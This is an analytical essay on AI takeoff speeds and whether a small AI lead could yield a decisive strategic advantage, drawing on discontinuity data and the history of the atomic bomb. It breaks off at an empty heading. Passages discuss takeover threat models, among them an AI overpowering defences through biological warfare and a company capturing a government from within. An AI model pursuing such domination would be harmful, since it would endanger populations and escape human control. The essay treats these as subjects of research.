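# Slow AI takeoff and sudden advantage from a single invention

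## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects. Researchers have long disagreed about how abrupt it will be. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky thought it would take between a few hours and a few years to go from human-like AI to superintelligence. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, later argued for a gradual takeoff.

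The dispute matters partly because people draw conclusions about power from it. They infer that if AI leaps ahead in one laboratory, the laboratory's owner may control what follows, whereas if AI improves smoothly and rivals stay close behind, ordinary competition among states and companies should settle the outcome. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased the second inference as he had often heard it. On this view, sudden technological jumps are very rare, no project will out-invent the rest of the world combined, and trade and theft spread whatever each project finds, so there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and they can form coalitions against it.

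Rivals are close. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Some closed developers are even closer to each other. On Epoch's capability index, models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 score about 159, 157, 156 and 155, with overlapping margins of error. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private-test figure is probably fairer, since developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. A laboratory that keeps its best model in-house may be further ahead than comparisons of released models show.

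Even so, these leads are only months long. Could an actor with such a small lead in AI still gain a sudden, large advantage, as the United States did in 1945 when it alone had the atomic bomb?

### Slow and fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by how long they last. As the research group AI Impacts summarises his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It is hard to say when a takeoff has begun and ended, so Christiano suggested a test based on world output instead. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles, before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

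World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore includes several years of growth far above familiar rates before output starts to double in a single year. The four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling starts, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which it doubles. Without this requirement, every takeoff would count as slow.

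In a fast takeoff, AI's effects go from modest to overwhelming with little in between. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky describes an extreme version in which economic growth stays near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ends the world. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The labels "slow" and "fast" are confusing. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could be over within a decade, which Bostrom would call moderate. It could also bring large changes sooner than a "fast" one, because AI transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the label for this reason and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Many writers use "soft" and "hard" in much the same sense.

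A more serious problem is that output and capability can grow at different rates. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 units and grows fivefold every year, while the rest starts at 100 and grows by 3%. Total output after each of the next five years is about 104, 109, 122, 175 and 428. It rises by only 75% over the first four years and then more than doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. Someone can therefore expect AI to improve gradually without expecting a slow takeoff by the output test.

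### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the largest kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The term describes an ability, which the holder may be too cautious or too ethical to use, as Kokotajlo points out in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, or may try to use and fail through bad luck. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be inadequate now, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry. The same entry treats domination as a much higher bar than the ability to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

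People who argue about policy often mean a smaller advantage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", a phrase that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* sets beside Bostrom's. A state can have military superiority while its rivals remain independent and dangerous.

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defined a weaker grade called a major strategic advantage. It is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where "catastrophic" means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. Sotala thus defines advantage by the harm it makes possible, instead of by control as Bostrom does. He notes that someone with merely human intelligence could start a third world war if they commanded a nuclear power's arsenal. By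 this definition, then, more than one government already has a major strategic advantage without ruling the world.

Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that a fast takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage but is not necessary. To win a conflict, an AI must be better at some form of attack than the world is at defending against it. A fast takeoff secures this by making the AI vastly better at everything, but an AI that was good enough at one crucial thing could also win. Sotala's example is an AI that can overpower the available defences with biological warfare and is moderately skilled at logistics and production, so that it can rebuild afterwards. He thinks a relatively small edge in one such competency may be enough if attack is easier than defence.

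Much depends on that "if". Sotala supports it with the security writer Bruce Schneier's observation that attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do. But in the same quoted passage, Schneier adds that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy the underlying system. Sotala is also writing about an AI that acts for itself and may not care if it wrecks the human economy, whereas a government would care. He notes that states avoid engineered pandemics for fear that the disease would spread back to them. His example therefore applies poorly to competition between states or companies, but his more general point still holds, that a lead in one capability might decide a contest between actors who are otherwise nearly equal. An AI could also make both gradual and sudden gains. Sotala (2016) wrote in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an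 AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power could at some point still find a way to become far more powerful.

The leader's identity also matters. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's doubts are about smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight a government if it can take one over from within, through lobbying and activism aided by better technology.

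### Broad and tall leads

A commenter on that review named two kinds of decisive advantage. A broad advantage is a systematic lead across many capabilities, and a tall advantage is an overwhelming lead in one very important capability.

The commenter also sketched how a tall lead might come about. Each capability has its own easy discoveries, which come in a burst once someone pursues it successfully. Later discoveries take more time and money. Work on different capabilities competes for the same resources, so actors who start with different strengths are likely to end up strong in different things. A tall lead can therefore exist in a race that is close overall. A follower with an average lag of four months on a general index could be level in most fields and years behind in one.

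Kokotajlo originally argued that a general lead of some months to three years might be decisive if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. That argument concerns a broad advantage, whereas an invention comparable to the atomic bomb would give a tall one. The commenter cautioned that although software turns ideas into capability with unusually few resources, it must eventually produce some capability outside software, which somebody has to build, to become a strategic threat. This caution applies to any invention that AI helps to make.

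### Three kinds of jump

Arguments about takeoff often use "jump" for three different events. AI capability jumps when a new system performs far better than people expected from the past trend. A technology jumps when a product such as a weapon or a drug, perhaps made with AI's help, suddenly works far better than anything before it. An actor's power jumps when its ability to prevail over others rises steeply. Any of these can happen without the other two.

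AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading human players of the board game Go, broke the trend in computer Go, although Yudkowsky says it contained only a small amount of innovation relative to earlier AI. No state gained power over another from it. Yudkowsky uses Bitcoin as his example of a technology that arrived suddenly without a leap in AI. He challenges gradualists to name an earlier cryptocurrency proposal that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led to a tenth as many transactions.

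Power can shift abruptly without a new invention. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, Christiano imagined capacity for AI research going quickly from a small share of the world's wealth to most of it. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then have 90%, because what it already owned had become more valuable. He thought this fairly unlikely, and said that without rapid changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

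Another commenter there cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with superior technology defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had also brought epidemic disease, seized or killed enemy leaders and gathered many local allies. The conquests are therefore weak evidence about what technology does by itself, but they show how quickly power can change hands when actors with very different resources meet.

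The claim that AI will improve gradually is only about AI capability. To conclude from it that nobody will pull far ahead, one must also assume that steadily improving AI produces steadily improving inventions, and that such inventions leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. Yudkowsky rejects the first assumption. He told Christiano that one can point to some step in any process that was continuous on some level, but that the effects on the world can still be sudden.

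### The argument in five premises

The case for a sudden advantage during gradual progress runs as follows.

1. AI capability rises gradually, and no developer's system leaps far above the trend.
2. Some inventions bring a large jump in power to whoever has them.
3. The actor with the most capable AI reaches one of these inventions first.
4. That actor keeps the invention to itself long enough to build and use it.
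5. The invention is enough to dominate rivals, whatever weapons and allies they already have.

If all five hold, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage although its AI was never more than slightly better than anyone else's.

Premise 1 is assumed here for the sake of argument. Christiano and other gradualists accept it because they think people can usually build a slightly worse version of something somewhat earlier. Those who reject it and expect one system to leap ahead can reach the same conclusion more directly. The premise is about capability and doesn't imply anything about when world output doubles.

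The conclusion also fails if any of the other four premises is false. Suppose a state whose AI is four months ahead sets out to design an aircraft that no existing radar can track. If the result is only a little harder to track than the previous model, premise 2 fails and the military balance barely changes. If a rival with slightly weaker AI but better aircraft laboratories finds the design first, premise 3 fails and the advantage goes to the rival. If the first squadron takes two years to build and the rival steals or rediscovers the design after four months, premise 4 fails, since both sides will be flying the aircraft at nearly the same time. If the leader alone has a full fleet but the rival can still retaliate with nuclear missiles from submarines, premise 5 fails because the leader still cannot dictate terms.

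All the premises must hold, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives premises 2 to 5 an even chance each, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give any one candidate invention about a 6% chance. At 80% each, the chance is 41%. There may be many candidates, however, and Sotala's 2018 post is largely about how the risk grows when any one of several paths would be enough. If ten inventions had independent chances of 6% each, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one succeeds, but real candidates would not be independent. Spies who can steal one design can probably steal the next, and a nuclear deterrent that survives one new weapon may well survive most of the others. So if premise 4 or 5 fails for one invention, it is likely to fail for many.

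## How sudden technological jumps are measured and how often they occur

The argument's second premise is that some inventions give whoever has them a large jump in power. Nobody keeps a statistical series for power, but long series exist for measures such as ship speed, building height and explosive strength, and they show how often a single invention has far exceeded the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, collects many of these cases.

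### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collect a quantity's record values over time and, at each new record, estimate how fast the quantity had been improving. They convert the new gain into years of progress at that rate, then subtract the years since the previous record. In their example, a quantity that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress and took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up exactly the progress expected for that century has no discontinuity.

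The researchers report every jump of more than ten years and call a jump of at least a hundred years large. They also classify a jump as "robust" if the new value clearly departs from an established trend. The robust jumps are better evidence, because a ragged or sparse series produces surprising values anyway.

Measuring a jump in years of progress at the previous rate makes the same jump count for less in a fast-moving field. A sudden doubling equals about 70 years of progress if the quantity had been growing by 1% a year, but only two years, too few to count, if it had already been doubling every two years. An invention in a fast-moving field could therefore be very useful to its owner and never appear in a study like this one.

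Explosives are a real example. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, from early gunpowder to the best chemical explosives of the 1940s, it rose from around 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 is a 2,250-fold increase, or slightly more than eleven doublings. At the earlier rate, that would have taken about 5,600 years.

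Grace (2015) got "something like 6000 years" using a slightly slower old rate, and the fuller data in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* give about 7,000. Both calculations use a constant percentage improvement in explosives each year. If the trend is instead a straight line of 1.5 units per thousand years, the bomb came three million years early, so the exact number doesn't mean much. But AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years when it leaves out the early gunpowder figure, and no sensible reading of the old trend makes the bomb less than a century early.

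### How often large jumps occurred

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some of them by offering a bounty, and pursued those for which it could find data. The resulting 38 trends, in about 21 areas, contained 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, which came from 63 events. Most of the jumps were departures from trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events produced a robust jump of a century's progress or more.

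| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
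| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
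| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. The average rate was about one such jump per trend every thousand years. These jumps made up an average of 14% of a trend's progress across all the trends, and 38% across those that had any.

Technology in general probably jumps less often than this. The researchers picked trends in which somebody already suspected a jump, so AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten events also come from closely related records for crossing the Atlantic. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some jumps because they covered only part of the history of some trends. Grace (2020) nevertheless concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than Grace had previously thought, though still not very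 common. They have not obviously become more frequent since 1800. Of the nine robust events since 1900, including those worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, seven had happened by 1960.

A rate of 0.1% a year per technology is weak reassurance, because Premise 2 needs a jump in only one technology out of many. If a hundred different quantities matter to military power and each has a 0.1% chance of a large jump every year, there would be one such jump per decade on average. If AI made research in all these fields ten times faster, there would be about one a year, assuming that jumps depend on the amount of research done and not on the time elapsed. This calculation is only an illustration, since the real rate is presumably well below AI Impacts' upper bound and nobody knows how many quantities belong on the list.

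### Smooth growth that ends in a jump

Some of the jumps in the table came from gradual improvement. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, and passenger liners had been getting steadily faster for about eighty years. Aircraft were improving more quickly than ships in both speed and range, but their speed did not affect the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross the ocean.

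The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which the best liners averaged by about 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, so ships kept the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing while aircraft gradually gained speed and range. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across without stopping in around 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped because aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years before they had the range to cross.

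This jump required three conditions. The new technology was improving faster than the old one in the quantity being measured (here, speed). It was useless for the purpose until it reached a minimum in a second quantity (a range of about 1,600 miles). By the time it reached that minimum, it was already much faster than the old technology. If aircraft had reached that range earlier, while they were still slow, the speed record would have risen smoothly.

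A ballistic missile needs a high speed to reach the minimum range because it has no power for most of its flight. Without air resistance or the curve of the Earth, a projectile fired at 45 degrees with speed *v* would travel *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles (about 2,600 kilometres), it would need a launch speed of roughly 5,000 metres per second. Its forward speed would be that figure divided by the square root of two, or about 6,900 knots.

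AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* lists a 1945 airliner, the Lockheed Constellation, as the previous record holder at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, probably reached around 10,000 knots in 1957. AI Impacts calculates that a missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots to keep the jump under a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. At that speed, it would have come down within 300 kilometres. However gradually rockets improved, the first ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic had to be far faster than any aircraft.

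Grace notes that someone following trends in rocketry could have predicted this jump, since rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft and the speed needed for an intercontinental flight was easy to work out. In a race between states, a leader gains less from a jump that its rivals can predict, because they can start their own programmes before it happens.

### Jumps that come from nature

The jump in superconductors came instead from a new class of materials. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. From the discovery of the effect in 1911 until 1986, the highest such temperature for any known material rose slowly from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to a little under 30. The accepted theory appeared to put the limit at about 30. Then researchers found that a class of ceramics could superconduct at higher temperatures. According to AI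 Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020), the first of these reached 35 kelvin in 1986, and the ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 in 1987. That one-year rise of 58 kelvin equaled about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year.

Nobody could have extrapolated this from earlier superconductors, because it depended on a fact about certain ceramics that physicists did not know and that their theory seemed to rule out. The 1986 material did give some warning. It was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and it mattered mainly because it pointed to a new class of materials. Any laboratory that read about it could start testing related materials.

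New physical principles don't always produce a jump. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) contrasts nuclear weapons with the jet-propelled car. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to take the land speed record were only slightly faster than the cars they beat. The rate of improvement did change, rising from 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet car to 164 afterwards, according to AI Impacts. Nuclear weapons did produce a jump, partly because of the large natural gap between the energy in chemical bonds and in atomic nuclei.

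Jumps and faster growth often come together. Fifteen of the trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. After 1987 the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, the leader may already have moved well beyond the first version of an invention by the time a rival has copied it.

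### Records that brought no power

The largest jumps in the table include some of the least useful inventions. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its cargo holds apparently never filled, it lost money for years, and its owners eventually sold it for laying telegraph cable. The estimate of how far ahead of its time it was also depends on the trend used. AI Impacts compared it with Royal Navy ships, which had been growing at an accelerating pace. Extending that acceleration reduces the estimate from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

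The Paris Gun gave Germany little military advantage. The German army used it in 1918 to frighten Parisians by shelling the city from 75 miles away, and its shells rose more than 42 kilometres. But the shells carried a small payload, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that a gun of this kind may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

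The R-7 missile was a poor weapon. According to New Space Economy, a website on the space industry, it took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, its launch sites were too large to hide from American spy planes, and better missiles soon replaced it. The R-7 set the speed record, but most of the military value came from its successors. A rival may therefore have longer to respond to a new invention than the date of its first success suggests.

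Penicillin was an important invention that produced no jump in the trends AI Impacts examined. American syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. The drug does not seem to have been much more effective against syphilis than the previous medicine, though it was far less unpleasant to take. AI Impacts looked only at syphilis, so penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of another disease.

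AI Impacts sorted the technological trends it studied by what they measure. Sixteen track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged two large jumps each. Six come closer to measuring what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and these had none. Six is a small sample, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. An engineer who cares about only one feature can push it very far by sacrificing the others, whereas overall performance depends on all of them.

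The atomic bomb was no improvement over TNT in cost per unit of explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 on average with development included. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosions cheaper. The bomb mattered because an aircraft can carry only so much weight, and one aircraft could now destroy a city. The importance of a record-breaking invention therefore depends on whether the record was for something that limited what its owner could do to an opponent. Explosive power by weight was such a limit, but the altitude a shell could reach was not.

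### Robin Hanson's case against lumpy innovation

Hanson, who took the gradualist side against Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks that people who worry about AI greatly overrate jumps. He calls progress lumpy when it arrives in a few big pieces instead of many small ones. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he repeated his view that one AI system is unlikely to suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world, because "innovation is rarely that lumpy".

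In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said that studies of innovation find most of it consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. As an example, he recalled a data series on the best locomotive of each period since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total improvement. He also used citations to measure how much each piece of research contributes. He said that their distribution looks much the same in every academic field, and that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He added that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work, which spreads their effect over time. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump of progress, but said computer science had produced lumps of that size before.

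*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that adds claims about AI in particular. Hanson writes that in sixty years of research, the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. One reader objected that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed. However, AI Impacts' own AI cases support Hanson. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the main contest in 2012.

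The strongest contrary data concern the financial returns on inventions. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on inventions from companies and universities and found that the most profitable 10% took between 48% and 93% of the total returns. At the upper end of that range, a few inventions produce nearly all the value, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of many small contributions. Scherer and Harhoff add that the returns are so uneven that even someone who backs many projects cannot count on an average result.

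But a profitable invention need not be a technical leap. A small improvement can make a lot of money in a large market, and IESE (2026), a business school, reports that the most technologically extreme patents are not the ones that bring the largest economic gains. Scherer and Harhoff's figures therefore count against Hanson's claim about where the value of innovation lies, but they are weak evidence of how often a technology jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' results mostly support Hanson on how often jumps occur. Even in trends chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, about 86% of progress did not come from jumps.

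Hanson mainly argues against a sudden leap by one AI system, which premise 1 already rules out. His argument is weaker as an objection to premise 2 because it describes typical innovations, while premise 2 concerns exceptional ones, and Hanson grants that a few of those occur.

A better reply accepts all of Hanson's evidence. *Lumpiness*, a page on a wiki about AI safety, distinguishes two ways in which many small insights might add up. Each might make a system slightly better, as Hanson seems to assume. Or most might make little difference until the last missing one is in place, when performance suddenly rises even though no single insight was large. The page offers this second case only as a possibility, but the Atlantic crossing of 1919 is a real example, since no single improvement to aircraft between 1903 and 1919 was anywhere near as large as the jump in the record. Hanson's own account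 of human origins follows the same pattern. In *The Age of Em*, he explains our victory over other primates mainly by the sharing of culture, which he thinks has a plausible threshold effect and so did not require our brains to differ much from theirs.

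## How gradual physics led to a sudden weapon, 1938 to 1945

The atomic bomb was the largest jump that AI Impacts measured, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosives. It is also the strongest evidence for premise 2, that some inventions bring a large jump in power. But physicists in several countries had spent years on the science behind it and published much of what they found. Whether AI could lead to something similar depends on which parts were gradual, which were sudden, and why.

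### Why nothing lies between TNT and the bomb

A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging the electrons that bind atoms together, while a nuclear explosive does so by splitting atomic nuclei, which are held together by a much stronger force. One molecule of TNT releases about 11 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms) when it explodes, and one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million when it splits. The TNT molecule and the uranium atom weigh nearly the same, so uranium can release roughly 18 million times as much energy per kilogram.

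Grace used a table of energy densities to explain the jump. The chemical source with the highest density is hydrogen, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the nuclear source with the lowest is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at about 584,000. Nothing in the table falls between them, so chemists could not have crossed this 4,000-fold gap by making better explosives.

The first plutonium bomb used only a small fraction of fission's energy advantage over chemical explosives, because most of its weight was casing and conventional explosive and most of its plutonium never split. It still released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

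Splitting one nucleus has no noticeable effect. A bomb has to split around a million billion billion of them almost at once, which requires a chain reaction. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus frees about 2.5 neutrons on average, and each of these may split another nucleus. If every fission causes two more, about 80 doublings will split all the nuclei in a kilogram.

But some neutrons escape through the surface, and the material absorbs others without splitting. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *k*) fissions, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* is above one, the reaction grows until the material blows itself apart. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons and *k* is higher. The critical mass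 is the amount of material at which *k* reaches one.

A nuclear bomb below the critical mass produces practically no explosion. Grace concludes that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons research each year, they would never have seen a nuclear bomb only slightly better than TNT.

A reader commented on Grace's post that weak nuclear explosives are possible, but even a weak first bomb would have been a large jump. A bomb made from impure plutonium can "fizzle" when the reaction starts too early and blows the material apart before much of it has split. It may then yield less than a thousand tons of TNT equivalent. The first plutonium bomb weighed a little under five tonnes, so if it had fizzled at 500 tons, it would still have been about a hundred times as powerful as its weight in TNT. That is roughly 3,600 years ahead of the old trend,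 compared with 7,000 years for the actual bomb by the same method.

### From an idea to a public discovery

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to London, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could release energy on an industrial scale or explode. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British navy to keep it secret. He didn't know which element would work, so he tested one after another. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the navy to withdraw the patent.

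That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons split uranium. Physicists had been splitting it since 1934 without realising. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy believed it had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi received a Nobel Prize for this in 1938. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) treats the discovery of fission as one of the hardest steps towards the bomb. The idea was simple in retrospect, but physicists and chemists had missed it for four years.

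In the six years before fission was discovered, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Ord writes that once the news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility independently within about a week. Szilard's lead of more than five years now gave him very little advantage, because the fact he had lacked was public and any good physicist could work out the rest.

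### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard tried to keep the next results from becoming public. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs his campaign from letters, cables and interviews. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that fission might release neutrons, that this could lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might need to stop publishing. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi, who was now at Columbia University in New York with Szilard, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered the call for secrecy with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about other matters and did not mention secrecy. The French team had good reason to think that the Americans would publish first if it waited.

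According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, two groups at Columbia had confirmed by mid-March that fission releases about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, outvoted Fermi and had the *Physical Review* hold back the papers. But Joliot-Curie's team had meanwhile published the same basic finding.

Szilard and his friends kept trying to persuade physicists to withhold their results, since nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Leading British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to help. Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep such a pact, and they needed the credit for their discoveries to raise money. They had also read a mistaken press report that Americans had already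 announced the result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, also attributes his refusal to an American publication that came out before everyone had joined the agreement.

On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks the campaign to keep such results secret nearly succeeded. Success would probably have delayed the news by only months, because the scientists at Columbia had made the same measurement independently and other laboratories could have done so too.

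Later attempts at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption incorrectly, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, a rare form of water, from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. Ord points out, as a reason for doubt, that Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in a leading journal that same year and the Germans apparently did not notice.

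Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper describing how to make what was later named plutonium. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were censoring their own work on fission without any government order. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard that Katja Grace did for the institute, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

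### From tons of uranium to a few pounds

In the spring of 1939, most physicists who thought about a bomb imagined one far too big to use. Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, estimated in May that it would need 44 tons of material, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect escaping neutrons. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and only 0.7% is the lighter form, or isotope, uranium-235, which splits much more readily.

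Physicists also tended to assume that a bomb would use slow neutrons, because nuclei absorb them more easily. But a reaction with slow neutrons would produce only a weak explosion, because it takes so long that the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has split.

In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a fast-neutron bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only "something like a pound or two" of it. The estimate was too low, but it was the first sign that an aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. According to Ord, the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British explained it, and the German programme apparently never did.

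A British government committee, code-named MAUD, estimated in its July 1941 report that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The uranium bomb of 1945 used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and yielded about 13,000 tons, so the estimate of explosive power per kilogram was close. But the committee expected a plant able to make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

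Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed his copy of the report without showing it to the scientists. The British-based physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and he and Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, then argued for a much larger effort. The United States fully committed in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received top priority. It spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years, compared with about $15 million over the previous three.

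### What had to be in place before anything exploded

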